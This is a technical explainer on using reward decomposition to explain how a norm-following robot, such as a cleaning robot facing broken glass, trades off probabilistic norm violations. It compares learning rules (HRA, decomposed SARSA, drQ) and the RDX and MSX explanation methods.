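# Explaining probabilistic trade-offs between norm violations with reward decomposition

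## What choice does the robot have to explain?

Reward decomposition is a technique for explaining the choices of robots and computer programs that act to maximize a numerical reward. Such a system usually compares its options using a single number for each. Reward decomposition splits that number into parts that each have a meaning, so that a person can see what counted for and against an option.

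The technique suits robots that have to follow norms, which are rules such as "do not let a person be injured". When a robot works among people, sometimes every option risks breaking at least one norm. The robot then has to weigh how likely each violation is against how bad it would be, and someone may later want to know why it chose as it did.

In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) give the example of a simulated robot vacuum cleaner in a room with broken glass on the floor. Vacuuming the glass damages the robot. If the robot leaves the glass, a person may walk in and get hurt, though the person may instead stay next door. Kasenberg and Scheutz wanted a planner that could resolve such conflicts in a principled way when outcomes depend partly on chance.

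### The robot's world

The robot acts in a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent acting repeatedly under uncertainty. Each state of the MDP specifies where the robot and the person are, how much battery and health the robot has left, and which messes are where. The robot's actions include moving, vacuuming, docking to recharge and warning the person. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state after the robot takes a given action in a given state.

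The simulated home has two rooms. The robot starts in Room 1 and the person in Room 2. At every time step, the person moves to the other room with probability 0.125 and, in most scenarios, makes a new mess with probability 0.2. Vacuuming removes one unit of dirt and uses two units of battery. The robot can recharge at the dock, but it cannot regain lost health.

A policy is a rule that fixes what the robot does in each state. Since the person moves at random, the same policy can lead to many different futures. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) give the usual way to calculate a policy's value, which is to add up the rewards along each possible future and average the totals, giving likelier futures more weight. When the process has no fixed end, the sum also needs a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards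 more. The cleaning example has γ = 0.99, so an event one step ahead counts 99 per cent as much as the same event now, and an event a hundred steps ahead counts about 37 per cent as much.

The best achievable value of a state s obeys a recursive rule, the Bellman optimality equation:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

Here T is the transition probability, R is the immediate reward, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state. A planner can compute V by value iteration, which starts from rough guesses and applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle.

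Kasenberg and Scheutz replaced the reward function with penalties for breaking norms. This barely changes the mathematics, because a penalty is a negative reward. The robot now minimizes its expected total penalty instead of maximizing its expected total reward.

### Norms that the robot may suspend

The robot has up to four norms, depending on the scenario. Each has a norm weight, a number that represents how much one violation counts relative to violations of the other norms.

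| Norm | Weight | What the formula requires |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rooms clean | 1 | At all times, every room is clean |
| Do not get damaged | 200 | At no time is the robot damaged |
| Do not injure people or let them come to harm | 40,000 | At no time is any person injured |
| Do not interrupt | 5 | The robot does not talk to a person until that person has stopped talking |

By these weights, one injury counts as much as 200 cases of damage to the robot, or 8,000 interruptions. The cleaning weight applies at every time step when a room is dirty, so a room that stays dirty forever incurs a total penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

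Each norm is a formula in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Software turns each formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that tracks the norm's status by changing state as events occur. The planner runs all the automata alongside the MDP, so each state of the combined model includes both the situation in the two rooms and the status of every norm.

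Kasenberg and Scheutz built on an earlier method that looks for the policy most likely to satisfy all the formulas at once. This method fails for the cleaning robot because the person keeps making messes and the battery keeps running low, so the probability that the rooms are always clean is zero whatever the robot does. All policies therefore tie at zero, and the method cannot rank a careful robot above a careless one.

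So they let the robot suspend a norm. At every time step it takes its physical action and also picks "keep" or "suspend" for each norm. If it keeps a norm, that norm's automaton moves on as usual and the robot pays nothing. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays where it was, as if the time step had not happened, and the robot pays the norm's weight. Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, describes the result in terms of omission: the violation cost for one norm is the discounted size of the smallest set of time steps that one would have to cut out of the robot's history for the rest to satisfy the norm. Multiplying by the weights and adding up over the norms gives

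violation cost = Σ γᵗ × (total weight of the norms suspended at step t)

The planner minimises the expected violation cost, which is the average of this quantity over all possible futures. It first finds the parts of the combined model where the robot could stay for ever while still satisfying the automata, suspending norms at a cost where necessary, and calculates the lowest-cost behaviour in each part. Value iteration then extends these costs to all the other states. The planner does this once, before the robot moves. After every step of the run, the robot recalculates which norms to count as suspended at which earlier moments, choosing the lowest-cost set of suspensions that fits what has happened. An unlucky outcome can therefore change the robot's record of its past suspensions as well as its next action.

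With four norms, there are sixteen combinations of keep and suspend for every physical action, and the time and memory needed for planning grow exponentially with the number of norms. The planner also needs to know every transition probability in advance, which Kasenberg and Scheutz concede is rare in practice.

Two easy cases illustrate the method. When cleaning is the only norm, the robot vacuums for as long as it can and then recharges, because suspending its duty briefly carries a smaller penalty than suspending it permanently with a flat battery. In another scenario, a puddle in Room 1 would damage the robot but evaporates within three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, compared with 200 for vacuuming, so the robot waits, and cleans Room 2 in the meantime if the person makes a mess there.

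### The broken glass

In the first version of this scenario, the robot cannot warn the person and has the norms on cleaning, damage and injury. If it ignores the glass for a single time step, the room is dirty, which carries a penalty of 1. The person walks in with probability 0.125, and an injury carries a penalty of 40,000, so the expected penalty for injury is 5,000. Ignoring the glass therefore carries an expected penalty of at least 5,001, and far more if the robot keeps ignoring it, because glass does not evaporate. Vacuuming the glass at once carries a penalty of 200 for the damage, so the robot vacuums.

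In the second version, the robot can warn the person, who may then enter the room safely. But the person is on the phone, so the norm against interrupting applies. The robot needs one step to reach the person, and the probability that the call is still going on by then is 0.8, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. After the warning, the robot leaves the glass on the floor permanently, which adds a penalty of 100. The total of 103.96 is below 200, so the robot interrupts the call and avoids damage to itself.

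| Option | Calculation | Expected violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the glass for one step | 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 | 5,001 (a minimum) |
| Vacuum the glass | 200 × 1 | 200 |
| Warn the person, then leave the glass | 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) | 103.96 |

### What an onlooker cannot see in the total

Suppose the owner comes home to a damaged vacuum cleaner and asks why it drove into the glass. The exact answer is that the planner scored vacuuming at least 4,801 points better than waiting. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) makes fun of this kind of unhelpful answer with an agent that reports "a 3.451 reduction in value" for some other policy.

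The total does not show which norm decided the choice. In the first version of the scenario, a guess would probably be right, since injury accounts for 5,000 of the 5,001 points. In the second version, the dirty room accounts for 100 of the 103.96 points because it stays dirty. Someone who knew the weights might still suppose that interrupting the phone call was the main drawback of warning the person, because an interruption weighs 5 and a dirty room only 1. To see which norm matters most, one has to split the total by norm, as reward decomposition does.

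The total also doesn't show the probability of harm. An expected penalty of 5,000 can come from a one-in-eight chance of a violation that weighs 40,000, or from the certain violation of a norm that weighs 5,000, and most people would want to know which. If the robot ignores the glass, the penalty in a single step is never 5,001; it is 1 if the person stays away and 40,001 if the person walks in. The owner sees the damage that the robot accepted but not the injury that it avoided, which probably would not have happened in that step anyway.

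Some planners use no probabilities, so their explanations cannot include any. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, also minimise weighted norm violations, but they assume the worst case wherever the agent does not know the facts, on the grounds that the possibilities need not be equally likely. In one example, a car should move right for an emergency vehicle (weight 1) but must not do so if a cyclist is there (weight 2). The car cannot tell whether there is a cyclist, so it stays put and accepts a certain violation of weight 1. A planner that minimised the expected weight of violations would move right whenever the chance of a cyclist was below one half. Because the weights are the same under both rules, an onlooker who saw only the car and its weights could not tell which rule it had followed.

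The discount factor is even harder to spot. Kasenberg and Scheutz introduced it to keep violation costs finite, and they call it debatable whether a future violation should count for less than a present one. They do not find the alternatives much better, since a fixed planning horizon is just as short-sighted and a temporary violation would not matter at all under an average cost per time step. In the glass scenario, if γ were 0.995 instead of 0.99, the violation cost of a permanently dirty room would be 200 instead of 100, that of warning the person would be about 204, and the robot would vacuum the glass and damage itself. Doubling the weight for cleaning from 1 to 2 has the same effect.

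Kasenberg and Scheutz chose the weights in the cleaning example, and their method requires someone to specify weights beforehand. The robot's choice is more sensitive to some weights than to others. In the first glass scenario, the weight for injury could fall from 40,000 to about 1,600 before waiting even one step became preferable to vacuuming, so people who disagree widely about that weight could still agree on the action. The choice between warning and vacuuming has no such margin, and it depends on a weight for tidiness that few people would think to question.

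Choosing weights well is difficult. Roijers and colleagues point out that it requires people to judge hypothetical trade-offs, which is much harder than picking from a set of actual alternatives, and harder still for a committee whose members want different things. In practice, engineers often run the system, look at what it does and adjust the weights. The *Practical Guide* objects that this takes the trade-offs away from the people who should make them. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan report the same trial-and-error tuning in an earlier technique that punished a learning agent for violating norms. Their method instead treats each norm as a separate objective.

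Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, assume that domain experts and ethics specialists will set the penalties together. Their own scale for a simulated self-driving car runs from 1 to 3 points and is only an illustration. They handle harm to people with a separate constraint that rules out any plan that breaks the rules on pedestrians and stopped school buses, so the car stops for pedestrians even in an emergency. This constraint is closer to a strict ranking of norms than to a penalty.

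The weights can also come from observation. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz take a set of norms and some recorded behaviour, and compute the weights under which the best policy comes closest to that behaviour. If the 40,000 had been computed this way, an owner who wanted to know where it came from would need to know whose behaviour the robot had observed.

The 2018 planner was not designed to answer any of these questions. Its designers left a mechanism for justifying questionable behaviour to observers for future work, and expected explicit norms to make this easier. They took it up a year later in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), which describes a shopping robot that can afford only one of the two things its user wants and has a stronger rule against stealing. When asked why it did not leave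 the shop with everything, the robot replies that it could have done so but would have broken more important rules, and it names those rules on request. In a test with 89 participants, people found these answers easier to understand than vaguer replies or literal renderings of the formulas, and reported a better understanding of how the robot makes decisions.

But every action in the shop has only one possible result. Kasenberg and colleagues call this assumption restrictive, because if results depended on chance, a robot might have to describe many possible futures to justify one decision. They left the question of how a robot should explain an outcome that is bad only through bad luck to empirical research.

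## How is an action's value divided among the norms?

To divide an action's value among the norms, a designer first has to divide the reward. At each time step, the robot receives a vector, which is a list with one entry per norm, instead of a single number. In the first glass scenario, the entries stand for cleaning, damage and injury. If the robot leaves the glass alone and the person walks in, the penalties for that step are (1, 0, 40,000). They add up to 40,001, the single penalty the robot would otherwise have received. The robot still minimises the total, so dividing the reward does not change which policy is best.

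### Why the parts add up

The quantity to divide is the action value Q(s, a). This is the expected discounted total reward if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy π. Each norm c also has a component value Q_c(s, a), which counts only that norm's entry in the vector. With two norms, the argument that the component values add up to the action value takes three lines:

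Q(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]

= E[Σ γᵗ (R₁(sₜ, aₜ) + R₂(sₜ, aₜ))]

= E[Σ γᵗ R₁(sₜ, aₜ)] + E[Σ γᵗ R₂(sₜ, aₜ)] = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a)

E stands for the average over all futures that can follow, and the sums run over time steps. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives these steps for a policy that picks its actions at random, but they work for any fixed policy and any number of norms. The last line relies on the linearity of expectation, which means that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even if the quantities depend on each other. Norm violations usually do, as when the same glass makes the room dirty and injures the person.

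The argument requires all the components to describe the same policy, since otherwise they are averages over different futures. It also requires the total to be a plain average, so the components don't add up to the total for a robot that gives bad outcomes extra weight.

Kasenberg and Scheutz did not divide their three totals, but the terms in their calculations sort easily by norm:

| Option | Cleaning | Damage | Injury | Interrupting | Total |
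|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the glass for one step | 1 | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,001 |
| Vacuum the glass | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Warn the person, then leave the glass | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3.96 | 103.96 |

The first row covers only one step, whereas a full action value also includes what the robot does next. In the first scenario, where the robot cannot warn anyone, its best option after waiting is to vacuum the glass one step late. This adds 0.99 × 200 = 198 for damage and brings the total to 5,199, ignoring later messes. Waiting would therefore only have postponed the damage to the robot, although someone who saw only the first row might think it would have prevented it.

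### Three learning rules

A robot that does not know the transition probabilities can estimate action values from experience, which is called reinforcement learning. After each step, the algorithm moves its old estimate part of the way towards a new one, which consists of the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. With a divided reward, it does this for every component:

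Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)]

Here r_c is the reward for norm c, s′ is the next state, and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1, which sets the size of the update. The difficult part is choosing a′, the action the robot is assumed to take in s′. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) compares three ways to choose it. In all three, the robot chooses its real actions by the sum of the components, except for occasional random actions to explore.

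The hybrid reward architecture (HRA), from van Seijen and colleagues, picks a separate next action for every component:

a′ = the action a with the highest Q_c(s′, a)

Each component therefore converges to the best value the robot could achieve if only that component mattered. But the robot can take only one action at a time. If the cleaning value is calculated as if the robot will vacuum next and the damage value as if it won't, their sum combines two futures that can't both happen.

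Decomposed SARSA uses the action that the robot really takes next:

a′ = the next action taken, including any random one

SARSA is short for state, action, reward, state, action, the five items used in each update. With SARSA, all components share one policy, so their values add up properly. However, this is the policy the robot follows while learning, when it takes a random action with some small probability ε. Designers normally switch this exploration off once the robot is in use, so the values describe a more erratic robot than the one people see. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that lowering ε does not solve the problem. An explanation compares the chosen action with rejected ones, and the robot can only learn accurate values for rejected actions by trying them.

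Decomposed Q-learning (drQ) first finds the action that is best overall, and then updates every component as if the robot will take that action:

a′ = the action a with the highest Q₁(s′, a) + … + Qₙ(s′, a)

The robot can explore freely because a random action affects which states it visits but not which next action the update assumes. Of the three rules, only drQ is designed to give component values for the policy the robot will follow after training.

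These rules predate their use for explanation. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an agent from subagents with separate reward functions and an arbitrator that chose the action with the highest summed value. They found that the whole agent reaches an optimal policy if each subagent learns by SARSA, but not if each learns by ordinary Q-learning, as HRA does. Van Seijen and colleagues knew that HRA's summed values are "generally not consistent" with the best policy, but accepted this because a component that depends on only a few features of the state is easier to learn. In a game where an agent collects fruit on a grid, HRA with one component for each possible fruit location clearly beat a standard method using the same neural network. It also performed above human level at *Ms. Pac-Man*.

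This shortcut can stop an agent from ever reaching a goal. In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) describe an agent that can stay where it is or reach one of two goals, either of which ends the run. Suppose both goals are worth 1 and γ is 0.9. Going to either goal then scores 1, but staying scores 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, because each component assumes that the agent will go to that component's goal next. The agent therefore stays put forever and gets nothing. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. They saw one in a maze game, where the agent went to the middle of the maze and did not move until a ghost came close.

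### The convergence theorem

Laroche and colleagues also tried a rule with the same a′ as drQ, and gave a short proof that its total reaches the optimum. The component updates add up to r + γ × (the summed value of the best overall action), the same update that ordinary Q-learning applies to an undivided reward. But a correct total is not enough for an explanation, because errors in two components could cancel out.

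Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that the components are correct too. Their theorem applies when the algorithm keeps a table with an entry for every state and action, under the usual conditions for Q-learning:

- The algorithm updates every pair of state and action infinitely often.
- For each pair, the learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number. The rates therefore shrink, though not so fast that learning stops early.

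Under these conditions, every component value converges with probability 1 to its true value under the optimal policy.

Proofs of this kind usually show that the update is a contraction, meaning that on average it shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ. The updates to drQ's components don't seem to be contractions at the start, because the action a′ depends on all the components together, so the target for one component can jump when another changes. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that they become contractions after a finite number of updates. The total converges whatever the individual components do. Once its errors are smaller than half the gap between the best action and the second best, the best action in each state stops changing. From then on the algorithm is evaluating a fixed policy, so each component's update is a contraction that leads to the right value.

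The last steps require a single best action in every state. If two actions tie on the total, there is more than one optimal policy, and these policies can have different component values. For the cleaning robot, a tie would occur in the second glass scenario if the weight for cleaning were 1.9604. Warning the person and leaving the glass would then have an expected penalty of 196.04 + 3.96 = 200, the same as vacuuming. Because vacuuming always damages the robot and the other plan never does, the damage component has no single correct value until the designer specifies how the robot breaks ties.

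Another limit is that drQ's components may each need the whole state as input. HRA learns quickly partly because each component can leave out most of the state. Under drQ, every component needs the best overall action, which may depend on the whole state. The positions of the person and the glass could otherwise be enough for the injury component, but it also needs the robot's battery level because that affects whether the robot will vacuum next. Laroche and colleagues note that their guarantee no longer holds when components use only part of the state, although learning still converged in their experiments.

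Once the overall policy has settled, each component value solves the ordinary Bellman equation for that policy. In the plain case that Juozapaitis and colleagues consider, it is therefore the expected return from one type of reward under the policy the robot follows. Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, study a broad class of algorithms that also update every component from the best overall action. They write that a single component's value has no specific meaning, such as an expected return, because it does not solve a Bellman equation of its own. This is true of the Bellman optimality equation, which would require the best action for that component alone, but not of the ordinary Bellman equation once the policy has settled.

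### The Cliffworld test

Juozapaitis and colleagues compared the three rules in Cliffworld, a small grid whose cells may contain cliffs, a monster, gold bars or treasure. It has four types of reward:

| Type | Reward |
|---|---|
| Cliff | −10 |
| Monster | −20 |
| Gold | +10 |
| Treasure | +1 for the upper chest, +15 for the lower one |

A run ends when the agent meets a cliff, the monster or a treasure. The best route leads around and along a row of cliffs to the lower treasure. The agents learned with one simple network for each reward type and a discount factor of 0.99.

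Because Cliffworld is small, Juozapaitis and colleagues could calculate exact component values from the known rules of the grid. At various points in training, they did this for the policy the agent would follow without exploration and measured how far the learned values were from the exact ones on average. With drQ and decomposed SARSA, the deviation fell almost to zero and the agents learned the best route. With HRA, the deviation stayed large and the agent did not learn that route.

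The component values reveal why the HRA agent fails in the cell directly below the lower treasure. It should go up, but it keeps going right into the wall until time runs out. The treasure component is calculated as if the agent will go up at the next step, so going right lowers its value only from 15 to 14.85, for one step's delay. The gold component is calculated as if the agent will go on to fetch the gold among the cliffs, which it could not do after taking the treasure because the run would be over. The sum for going right therefore includes both the treasure and the gold, so the agent keeps choosing it and collects neither.

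This experiment is strong evidence against HRA but gives little basis for choosing between drQ and decomposed SARSA. Exploration had little effect on SARSA's values in Cliffworld, and a version of the grid with random movement errors gave similar results. The case for drQ over SARSA rests mainly on the theorem.

### Wrong values for norms

Once learning has finished, HRA can underestimate the robot's expected penalty for a norm but never overestimate it. Its value for a norm is the lowest penalty that any policy could achieve for that norm after the first action, and the robot's actual policy may incur more. HRA can therefore miss violations that the robot will commit.

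Suppose the chance of an injury in the first glass scenario were only 0.001 at every step. Waiting one step then has an expected penalty of 1 for the dirty room and 40 for injury. HRA adds nothing for damage, because it calculates the damage component as if the robot will never vacuum the glass, but the cleaning and injury components as if it will do so at the next step. The sum is 41, compared with 200 for vacuuming now, so the robot waits. The numbers are the same at every later step, so it waits forever. Its expected penalty is then 100 for cleaning and 4,000 for injury, which together are a hundred times HRA's estimate of 41. A robot using drQ would vacuum the glass immediately.

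Decomposed SARSA can also report violations that will not happen. For example, suppose a robot has warned the person and now leaves the glass on the floor. If exploration during training made it drive into the glass with probability 0.01 at each step, the damage component would be about 100 and the cleaning component about 50. Without exploration, the robot never touches the glass, so the correct values are 0 for damage and 100 for cleaning. The robot would take the same action in both cases, so watching it would not reveal the error.

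A violation can only count against an action, so a norm's component value must be wrong if it adds to the action's total. Juozapaitis and colleagues caught such an error in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, where HRA gave large positive values to components that could only be negative. They traced it to the optimiser, which produced small positive values early in training that the updates then amplified. The error would have been very hard to notice in an undivided total.

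HRA nevertheless remained in use for explanations. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed people bar charts of component values from agents trained with HRA to drive on a motorway and to play *Ms. Pac-Man*. They checked that the driving agent learned about as well as one with an undivided reward, but an agent can drive well and still have component values that describe some other policy. HRA's values may well be good enough for the participants' task, which was to work out what the agents prioritised, but they are a poor basis for telling someone which norms a robot is going to break.

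### Learning methods in current use

Learning methods have since moved towards a single policy for all components. RD², a 2020 method that *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) discusses alongside HRA, uses the best overall action in every update. Many newer methods are actor-critic: they train one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate their value. A critic with one output per component usually evaluates the actor's policy, so all the outputs refer to the same behaviour and avoid HRA's conflict between next actions.

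MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give a general recipe for converting an actor-critic method to divide its value estimates. The critic has one output per reward component, each trained on its own reward, and the actor improves its policy using the weighted sum of these outputs. They tested this on soft actor-critic, a popular method, in eight simulated environments. The plain conversion did worse than the undivided original, but two changes made it match or slightly exceed the original.

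One of these changes determines which critic's estimates to use. Soft actor-critic trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates to avoid overestimating an action's value. If the algorithm took the lower estimate separately for each component, it might combine the cleaning value from one critic with the injury value from the other, and the sum would be too low. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore take all the components from whichever critic has the lower total. The other change balances the components' training signals when they conflict.

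Soft actor-critic also rewards the agent for keeping its actions somewhat random, and MacGlashan and colleagues treat this bonus as an additional component. If a robot learned its norms this way, part of each action's value would come from the bonus rather than from any norm, and the values in an explanation that left the bonus out would not add up to the total.

Divided critics are common in work from 2026, though mostly to help with training:

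- *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a critic that estimates the value of each objective before weighting. The weights are among the critic's inputs, because they determine which policy it has to evaluate.
- *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) also uses a critic with one output per objective, so that one network can cover many different sets of weights.
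- In *Contact-Guided Exploration for Non-Prehensile Locomanipulation with Multi-Critic RL* (2026), a robot that moves objects without grasping them learns separate values for three groups of rewards. Its learning algorithm, PPO, evaluates the policy that collected the data, so the values include that policy's randomness, as in decomposed SARSA.
- *Momba* (2026) reports a direct comparison between a critic with separate outputs and one that learns only the total. Their performance was nearly identical, which suggests that a divided value need not make the robot any worse at its task.

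*TalkToAgent* (2025) uses reward decomposition for explanation and automates the first step. A language model reads the reward function's code, identifies the meaningful parts and rewrites the code to return them separately. The system then splits action values by component and by time, to show when each reward is expected. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts reward decomposition among the methods that explain a single choice of action rather than a whole policy.

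### Exact values from a known model

The cleaning robot does not need any of these learning rules, because its planner knows all the transition probabilities. The planner can first find the best policy π from the undivided total, as Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner already does, and then hold π fixed while it solves one set of equations for each norm:

Q_c(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R_c(s, a, s′) + γ Q_c(s′, π(s′))]

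The policy already determines the next action, so the equations contain no "max" and are linear. They have exactly one solution when γ is below 1, and the planner can solve them directly or by repeated updating. Juozapaitis and colleagues computed their exact values for Cliffworld in much the same way. For waiting one step in the first glass scenario, the equations give the correct value of 198 for damage, whereas HRA would give 0.

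With four norms, this means evaluating one fixed policy four times, which usually adds little to the work of finding the policy. The planner records which norms the robot suspends at each step, so the penalties need no further sorting.

The planner finds all the actions with the lowest expected violation cost and picks one of them, so π must include the tie-breaking rule. In some models, the planner must also take a random action now and then, because the lowest-cost actions alone could keep the robot from ever satisfying its norms. The component values must then include those random actions, since the robot will take them. Kasenberg and Scheutz were able to avoid random actions in every scenario they tested.

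The planner can also leave the weights out of the equations and multiply by them at the end. Changing a weight then gives new totals for the same policy without solving the equations again. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that these totals do not show what the robot would do under the new weights. If the weight for cleaning were doubled, for example, the new total for warning the person would be the correct value under the old policy, but a robot that planned with the new weights would vacuum instead.

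## How do the divided values show why one action won?

Once every action has a component value for each norm, the obvious way to compare two actions is to subtract one set of values from the other. In 2018, Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, gave the resulting list the name reward difference explanation (RDX). For actions a₁ and a₂ in state s, the entry for norm c is

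Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive entry is an advantage of a₁ and a negative entry is a disadvantage. Because each action's component values add up to its total, the entries add up to the difference between the two totals. Designers usually draw an RDX as a bar chart with one bar per norm. For the cleaning robot, a norm counts in favour of the action with the lower expected penalty for violating it.

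### The bars for the broken glass

These are the differences for three comparisons, using the penalties that Kasenberg and Scheutz calculated:

| Comparison | Cleaning | Damage | Injury | Interrupting | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum rather than ignore for one step | +1 | −200 | +5,000 | 0 | +4,801 |
| Warn rather than vacuum | −100 | +200 | 0 | −3.96 | +96.04 |
| Warn rather than ignore for one step | −99 | 0 | +5,000 | −3.96 | +4,897.04 |

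In the first scenario, vacuuming beats ignoring the glass even though it loses 200 points for damaging the robot. Cleaning contributes one point to its lead, and the norm against injury accounts for the rest. In the second scenario, vacuuming loses to warning by 96.04 points. Without the norm against damage, vacuuming would have no penalty and would win.

The injury bar is zero when the robot compares warning with vacuuming, because both options keep the person safe. Suppose the owner asks why the robot interrupted a phone call. If the robot compares warning with vacuuming, it will answer that it interrupted to avoid damage to itself. If it compares warning with ignoring the glass, it will answer that it interrupted to prevent an injury. Both answers are correct, but they would leave the owner with very different impressions. An RDX therefore needs to compare the chosen action with the one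 the person had in mind when asking. A system that always compares against the second-best action would use vacuuming here and not mention the injury.

The first row covers only the single step of ignoring the glass. With full action values, which include the 198 points for vacuuming one step late, the damage bar shrinks from −200 to −2, while the injury bar stays at +5,000. The damage bar shrinks because the robot expects the damage under both options, but an owner who saw the −2 might conclude that the robot gives damage little weight.

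### The smallest set of reasons

Four bars are easy to read, but some systems have many more. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention the reward function for the computer game *Dota 2*, which adds up more than ten types of reward. To shorten the list, they define a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which consists of a set of advantages, MSX⁺, and a set of disadvantages, MSX⁻. The calculation has four steps:

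1. Add up the sizes of all the disadvantages: d = Σ |Δ_c| over the norms with Δ_c < 0.
2. Find the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them: MSX⁺ is the smallest set M with Σ Δ_c > d, summing over the norms in M.
3. Take the sum of the advantages in MSX⁺ and subtract the smallest of them. The result is v, the "just-insufficient advantage".
4. Find the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs v: MSX⁻ is the smallest set M with Σ |Δ_c| > v, summing over the norms in M.

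The advantages in MSX⁺ prove that a₁ is better because they outweigh all its disadvantages, which total d. MSX⁻ shows why every advantage in MSX⁺ is necessary. If one were missing, the rest would add up to at most v, which the disadvantages in MSX⁻ alone would outweigh. A program can find MSX⁺ by adding advantages from the largest down until their sum exceeds d. If several sets have the same size, it selects the one with the largest sum and breaks any remaining ties by a fixed order.

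For vacuuming the glass rather than ignoring it, d is 200. The injury norm contributes 5,000, so it forms MSX⁺ by itself. Removing it from the set leaves v = 0, and damage is the only disadvantage, so MSX⁻ is the damage norm. The explanation is that the robot vacuumed to prevent an injury, although vacuuming would damage the robot.

For warning rather than vacuuming, d is 100 + 3.96 = 103.96. The damage norm contributes 200, which again suffices alone, so v is 0. Cleaning and interrupting each exceed 0, and the rule picks the larger, cleaning. The resulting explanation is that the robot warned the person to avoid being damaged, although this would leave the room dirty. It omits the interruption, which is awkward if that is what the owner complained about.

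When a single advantage is enough to outweigh all the disadvantages, v is 0 and MSX⁻ contains only the largest disadvantage, however small. With the full action values for the first scenario, the MSX would still list damage as the critical disadvantage. Damage would count for only 2 points against 5,000, so readers need to see the numbers alongside the MSX.

If the weight for cleaning were 2 instead of 1, the robot would vacuum, and two advantages would be necessary to explain why. The bars for vacuuming rather than warning would be +200 for cleaning, −200 for damage and +3.96 for interrupting. Cleaning and damage cancel out, so interrupting decides the choice despite its small weight of 5. MSX⁺ then contains both cleaning and interrupting, because their total of 203.96 exceeds the disadvantage of 200, which cleaning alone only equals. In this edge case, the fourth step has no solution, since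 v and the only disadvantage are both 200. Replacing "greater than" with "at least" in that step would fix it.

Erwig and colleagues had already defined the first of the two sets, and they tested how much it shortens explanations in a game where an agent has 100 steps to collect fruit on a grid while lightning strikes at random. The game has nine types of reward, one for each of eight fruit locations and one for lightning. In one state, the agent prefers moving right to moving up. Four types of reward count against this and add up to 0.20, while the three largest advantages add up to 0.22, so those three are enough to explain the choice. A single fruit is enough to explain why moving right beats moving left, because its advantage of 0.14 outweighs disadvantages of about 0.12. One type of reward was enough for the vast majority of action pairs under the best policy.

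These sets are small partly because each explains only one comparison. Erwig and colleagues contrast this with a 2009 method that had to prove the best action was better than all the others at once. That usually takes more reasons, because the reasons an action is better can differ from one alternative to the next. Fully explaining why the robot warned the person would require both comparisons from the table, and so both the damage norm and the injury norm.

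### What the bars revealed about a spacecraft

Juozapaitis and colleagues built an interface that replays a saved run and shows the RDX and MSX for any two actions at any point. They expected it to be most useful to people who train such agents, and tried it on the Lunar Lander simulation. The reward has eight parts. Four are a penalty of 100 for crashing, a bonus of 100 for landing safely, and separate penalties for fuel used by the main engine and the side engines. The other four are shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning. They are based on the craft's angle, whether its legs touch the ground, its distance from the landing pad, and its speed.

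The agents trained with drQ and decomposed SARSA learned to land consistently, but the shaping rewards determined almost all their choices, which surprised Juozapaitis and colleagues. In a typical state near the landing pad, where one would expect the crash penalty to matter most, speed and distance dominated the MSX for firing the main engine rather than doing nothing. The crash penalty and the landing bonus had hardly any influence. A designer would want to know this because the shaping rewards are only meant to help the craft land.

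However, the crash bar can be short even when the penalty for crashing is very large. Firing an engine one step later may hardly change the chance of crashing if the agent can correct its course afterwards. The injury bar in the phone call scenario is zero for a similar reason, although injury has by far the largest weight. Bars measure how much two actions differ on a norm, so a reader has to look at the norm's weight to see how much it matters to the robot in general.

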